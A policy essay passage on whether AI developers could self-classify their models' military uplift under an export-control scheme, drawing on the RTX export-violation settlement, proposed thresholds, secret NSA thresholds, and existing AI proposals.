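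Who classifies a product depends on the customer as well as the code. A product customised for a government goes to the bureau even if its encryption is ordinary. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would go to officials if its developer had adapted it for a foreign army, regardless of its test scores.

### When companies classify badly

Self-classification can fail badly, as it did at RTX, the American defence contractor formerly called Raytheon Technologies. In a settlement the State Department (2024) announced in August 2024, RTX agreed to pay $200 million over unauthorised exports, some of which resulted from a failure to classify products properly. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2024) reports 750 violations and lists the other terms: a 36-month agreement, at least one audit and a special compliance officer for at least two years.

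The violations took place between August 2017 and September 2023. According to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024), the State Department blamed most of them on Rockwell Collins, an aerospace company that RTX's predecessor had bought in 2018, and found "a clear pattern" of classification errors there. Some of the resulting exports sent technical data to China. In one case described in GRC Report's *RTX Corp Faces $200 Million Fine for Export Violations*, employees shared information with Chinese citizens in Shanghai about an aluminium display housing for the F-22 fighter, and the company decided only later that the information was more sensitive than it had thought. A company can easily misjudge a part like this, which doesn't look like a weapon, if nobody asks which aircraft it was for.

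Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* describes the violations as largely inadvertent. That is somewhat reassuring about the company's motives but not about self-classification, because careless firms can cause as much damage as dishonest ones. The errors also persisted after Rockwell Collins was acquired, since the buyer inherited its classifications.

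RTX reported all of the violations itself, in 113 voluntary disclosures. Companies evidently do report their own violations, and they have good reason to, since regulators are more lenient with those that do. But officials apparently didn't catch the problem themselves in six years, and nobody knows how many misclassified products other firms haven't reported, so the disclosures can't give an error rate for exporters in general.

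The penalty was about $267,000 per violation, and the total was roughly one day of RTX's sales. The cost of the audits and the damage to the company's reputation were probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty itself.

### The same arrangement for uplift

A version for AI models could have these steps:

1. The government publishes a list of military tasks and a threshold for each. One task might be to write software that keeps a drone within 50 metres of its course for ten minutes under jamming.
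2. Before release, the developer draws out the model's full ability, measures how much it helps people with each task, and keeps dated records.
3. If the results are clearly below every threshold, the developer releases the model at once and includes it in a yearly report.
4. If a result is close to a threshold, or the developer has customised the model for a foreign military, it asks for a ruling. It may release the model after 30 days if officials haven't objected.
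5. If a result is above a threshold, the developer needs permission to offer that ability abroad, or it adds safeguards and tests again.
6. The developer is liable for carelessness, such as skipping a test or hiding a result.

Holding developers liable only for carelessness would be milder than American export law, under which the State Department can impose civil penalties on a company for an honest mistake. Strict liability is tolerable for a camera because its maker can measure the frame rate. But two competent teams could get different answers when measuring the same model's uplift, and a developer that expected to be punished for an honest error would have a reason to measure as little as possible.

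| Part of the judgement | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring uplift | Tests every model and keeps the records | Tests borderline models against its secret baselines and audits some of the others |
| Setting the threshold | Comments on drafts | Publishes the thresholds under a law |
| Deciding the response | Applies the published rule and may still refuse any customer | Rules on borderline cases, grants or refuses permission, and punishes carelessness |

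The developer would do most of the measuring, because it is better at drawing out what a model can do. The state would set the threshold, because that depends on how much risk the public should bear. Each side would check the other, since the developer couldn't quietly change the threshold and officials would have to apply one they had already published.

The design wouldn't have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because export law covers transfers to foreigners, and a sale by an American company to the American military isn't an export. The design would mostly cover cases that neither side was arguing about, such as a foreign arms maker with an ordinary subscription.

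### Late discoveries and general-purpose models

The thermal camera will record 30 frames a second unless someone alters it, but a model's abilities depend on the instructions, tools and extra training that people give it, and people discover some of them only after release. Commerce imposed its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release because of a newly reported way past their safeguards. If Anthropic had classified Fable 5 as harmless because of those safeguards, the classification would have been out of date almost at once.

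Each classification could therefore expire after a set period, perhaps six months, or sooner if the model is significantly updated or its safeguards seriously fail. Export law offers a partial precedent for considering newer evidence. A camera maker that classifies its own product for a military end user must rely on documents from the time of development, but officials making a ruling may use later evidence.

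Commerce can also put an item that appears nowhere else on its list into a temporary group of entries if the Pentagon and the State Department agree that the item gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In January 2020 it used this group to control software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial imagery. Officials could list a newly discovered AI ability in the same way while they worked out a permanent threshold.

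The "specially designed" test would not work for general-purpose models. A company can claim an exclusion for software it develops for general use, or for both civilian and military customers, and nearly every leading model fits that description. If the government copied the test, a chatbot that was very good at drone guidance would escape control because its developers had also intended it for civilian uses. Thresholds for AI would have to work like the one for navigation drift, which applies regardless of what the designer intended.

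The existing lists could also supply goals for the tests. Testers could measure how often a team reaches a listed level of performance with and without the model. They would have to choose the level carefully, because 520 metres of drift in an hour is a standard for expensive navigation equipment. A cheap munition that flies for 20 minutes could drift much faster and still hit a target.

### Listed features and added ability

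Export lists mostly describe what a product can do, whereas uplift is what a product adds. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, applies this distinction to the controls on Anthropic's models. A government could restrict only models that materially expand an adversary's options beyond what is already available elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. He thinks there is a serious case for each approach. Controlling what everyone can already get hurts American firms and their allies a lot and denies an enemy little. But nobody can take back an ability that has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late.

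Hoefer adds that governments will tend to favour the second approach because it is much easier to run. That seems right, since an official can check a list of abilities in an afternoon, while estimating what an adversary could do without a model requires intelligence that may be wrong or out of date.

Just Security describes a test that judges content alone. The Law Reform Institute and a specialist who had analysed commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department assessed whether leading models could produce information that would probably be controlled under ITAR. The article concludes that this concern isn't hypothetical. Developers could copy the method now by asking their models about listed weapons and having a specialist classify the answers. The test would show whether a model gives out controlled information, but an army that already has that information would gain nothing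 from the model's answers.

Export law takes some account of what is available elsewhere. A part can escape the "specially designed" test if it matches one already in ordinary production, and officials consider other countries' controls when deciding whether to add an item to the Munitions List because of its military advantage. Rules for AI could combine a list with this kind of comparison. A list of abilities would determine which models need testing, and uplift over the best free model would determine which of those need permission.

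### Measuring until the answer suits

A developer that classifies its own model can run several trials and report only the most favourable result, which is mostly not a problem when exporters classify their own cameras. If a model's true uplift is exactly at the threshold, a fair trial is about as likely to land below it as above it. A developer that runs three such trials therefore has about a seven in eight chance of getting at least one result below the threshold.

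Medical researchers face the same temptation, and many journals and regulators require them to register a trial before it starts. Developers could send the government a short plan before each trial and report the results of every trial, including those they abandoned. An auditor could then compare the plans with the reports.

Developers also have a financial incentive to misclassify their models. If asking for a ruling would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $100 million in sales, and officials would catch one in five false classifications, a fine would have to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. RTX paid less than half that amount for 750 violations. Larger fines would help, though better detection might help more. Protecting employees who report false records would also help.

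Other companies would err towards caution. Anthropic cut off every customer in June because it couldn't quickly separate foreigners from Americans, and a developer afraid of a penalty might likewise refuse everyone who asks about navigation sensors. Pipeline inspectors would then lose a useful tool even though no official had ordered the refusal. Quick rulings are the best protection against this, because a developer that has one can sell without guessing whether the sale is allowed.

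### Ruling on a secret threshold

Developers can't truly self-classify their models under Executive Order 14409 because the hacking threshold is classified and they aren't allowed to read it, though they can ask whether a model under development meets it. This resembles a commodity jurisdiction request but lacks most of the protections. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for a response and that developers have limited means of challenging the result. The text published by the Federal Register also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

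Developers can't decline the "covered frontier model" label either. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the NSA may assess any model, whether or not its developer takes part, and quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

A public warning line set below the secret threshold would solve part of the problem. Suppose the secret threshold for some task is an uplift of 20 percentage points. The government could require developers to request a ruling on any model that adds 10 points or more in a public test. A developer that measured 14 would send in its model, and officials would test it, compare it with what they know about adversaries and reply within 30 days. The developer would learn only the ruling. Several rulings would gradually reveal the approximate threshold, so officials might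 have to change the test tasks occasionally.

The warning line should apply to each step of a task as well as to the whole. In the earlier example of an army that lacked only navigation software, a public test of the whole project showed an uplift of 7 points, although the army stood to gain far more. A line at 10 points would have missed this, but a separate line for writing the software would have sent the model to officials.

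The developer would also need someone to appeal to. The State Department hears appeals internally, which is a weak check, but it answers in writing by a deadline. An appeal on a secret threshold could go to a cleared assessor outside the NSA, such as one of the research centres in the Federation of American Scientists' plan.

### Whether there are enough models to need it

Governments let exporters classify their own goods partly because there are too many products for officials to examine. But only a few dozen leading AI models appear each year, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests many of them before release, so a government might not need to trust developers with the first judgement.

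But a state that tested every leading model for hacking and biology would still have to test them for drone guidance, targeting, supply planning and every other military task on the list, and retest them after each update. Trials with human engineers last for weeks. If the government's testing centre spent its whole $10 million budget on 30 rulings a year, it would have about $333,000 for each. Self-classification would let the centre spend that money on the hard cases.

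Officials in Washington don't appear to combine their knowledge well even for a single case. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and hadn't needed to. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was the testing centre's job. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies.

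### What people have proposed for AI

Several people have proposed parts of this arrangement, but no published proposal seems to combine public military thresholds, classification by the developer, rulings with a deadline and penalties for carelessness.

The Commerce Department came fairly close to the reporting part of self-classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* would have required developers of powerful "dual-use foundation models" to report regularly to the government. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials would have learned which models existed and how they were tested, but companies wouldn't have had to classify their models by how much they helped with particular weapons.

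Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touch-Up, Not an Overhaul* suggests sorting models and hardware into tiers by risk and intended use. It also suggests shared testing laboratories and licence agreements that officials have checked in advance. The tiers resemble the encryption export rules, but sorting by intended use is harder for a general-purpose model, because a user such as a drone engineer decides on the use long after the developer has classified the model.

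Gupta and Reddie leave the testing to CAISI, so under their proposal the developer makes no first judgement. Hoefer asks mainly for a published standard that connects test findings with restrictions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that any such standard has to be precise because nobody can comply with or enforce a rule about a category of products without a way to tell which products belong to it. "Material uplift" doesn't meet that requirement yet, unlike the limit of nine frames a second.

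Commerce could probably try the arrangement with foreign customers first, since it has already used export law against two hosted models. Extending it to customers inside the United States would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing before release.
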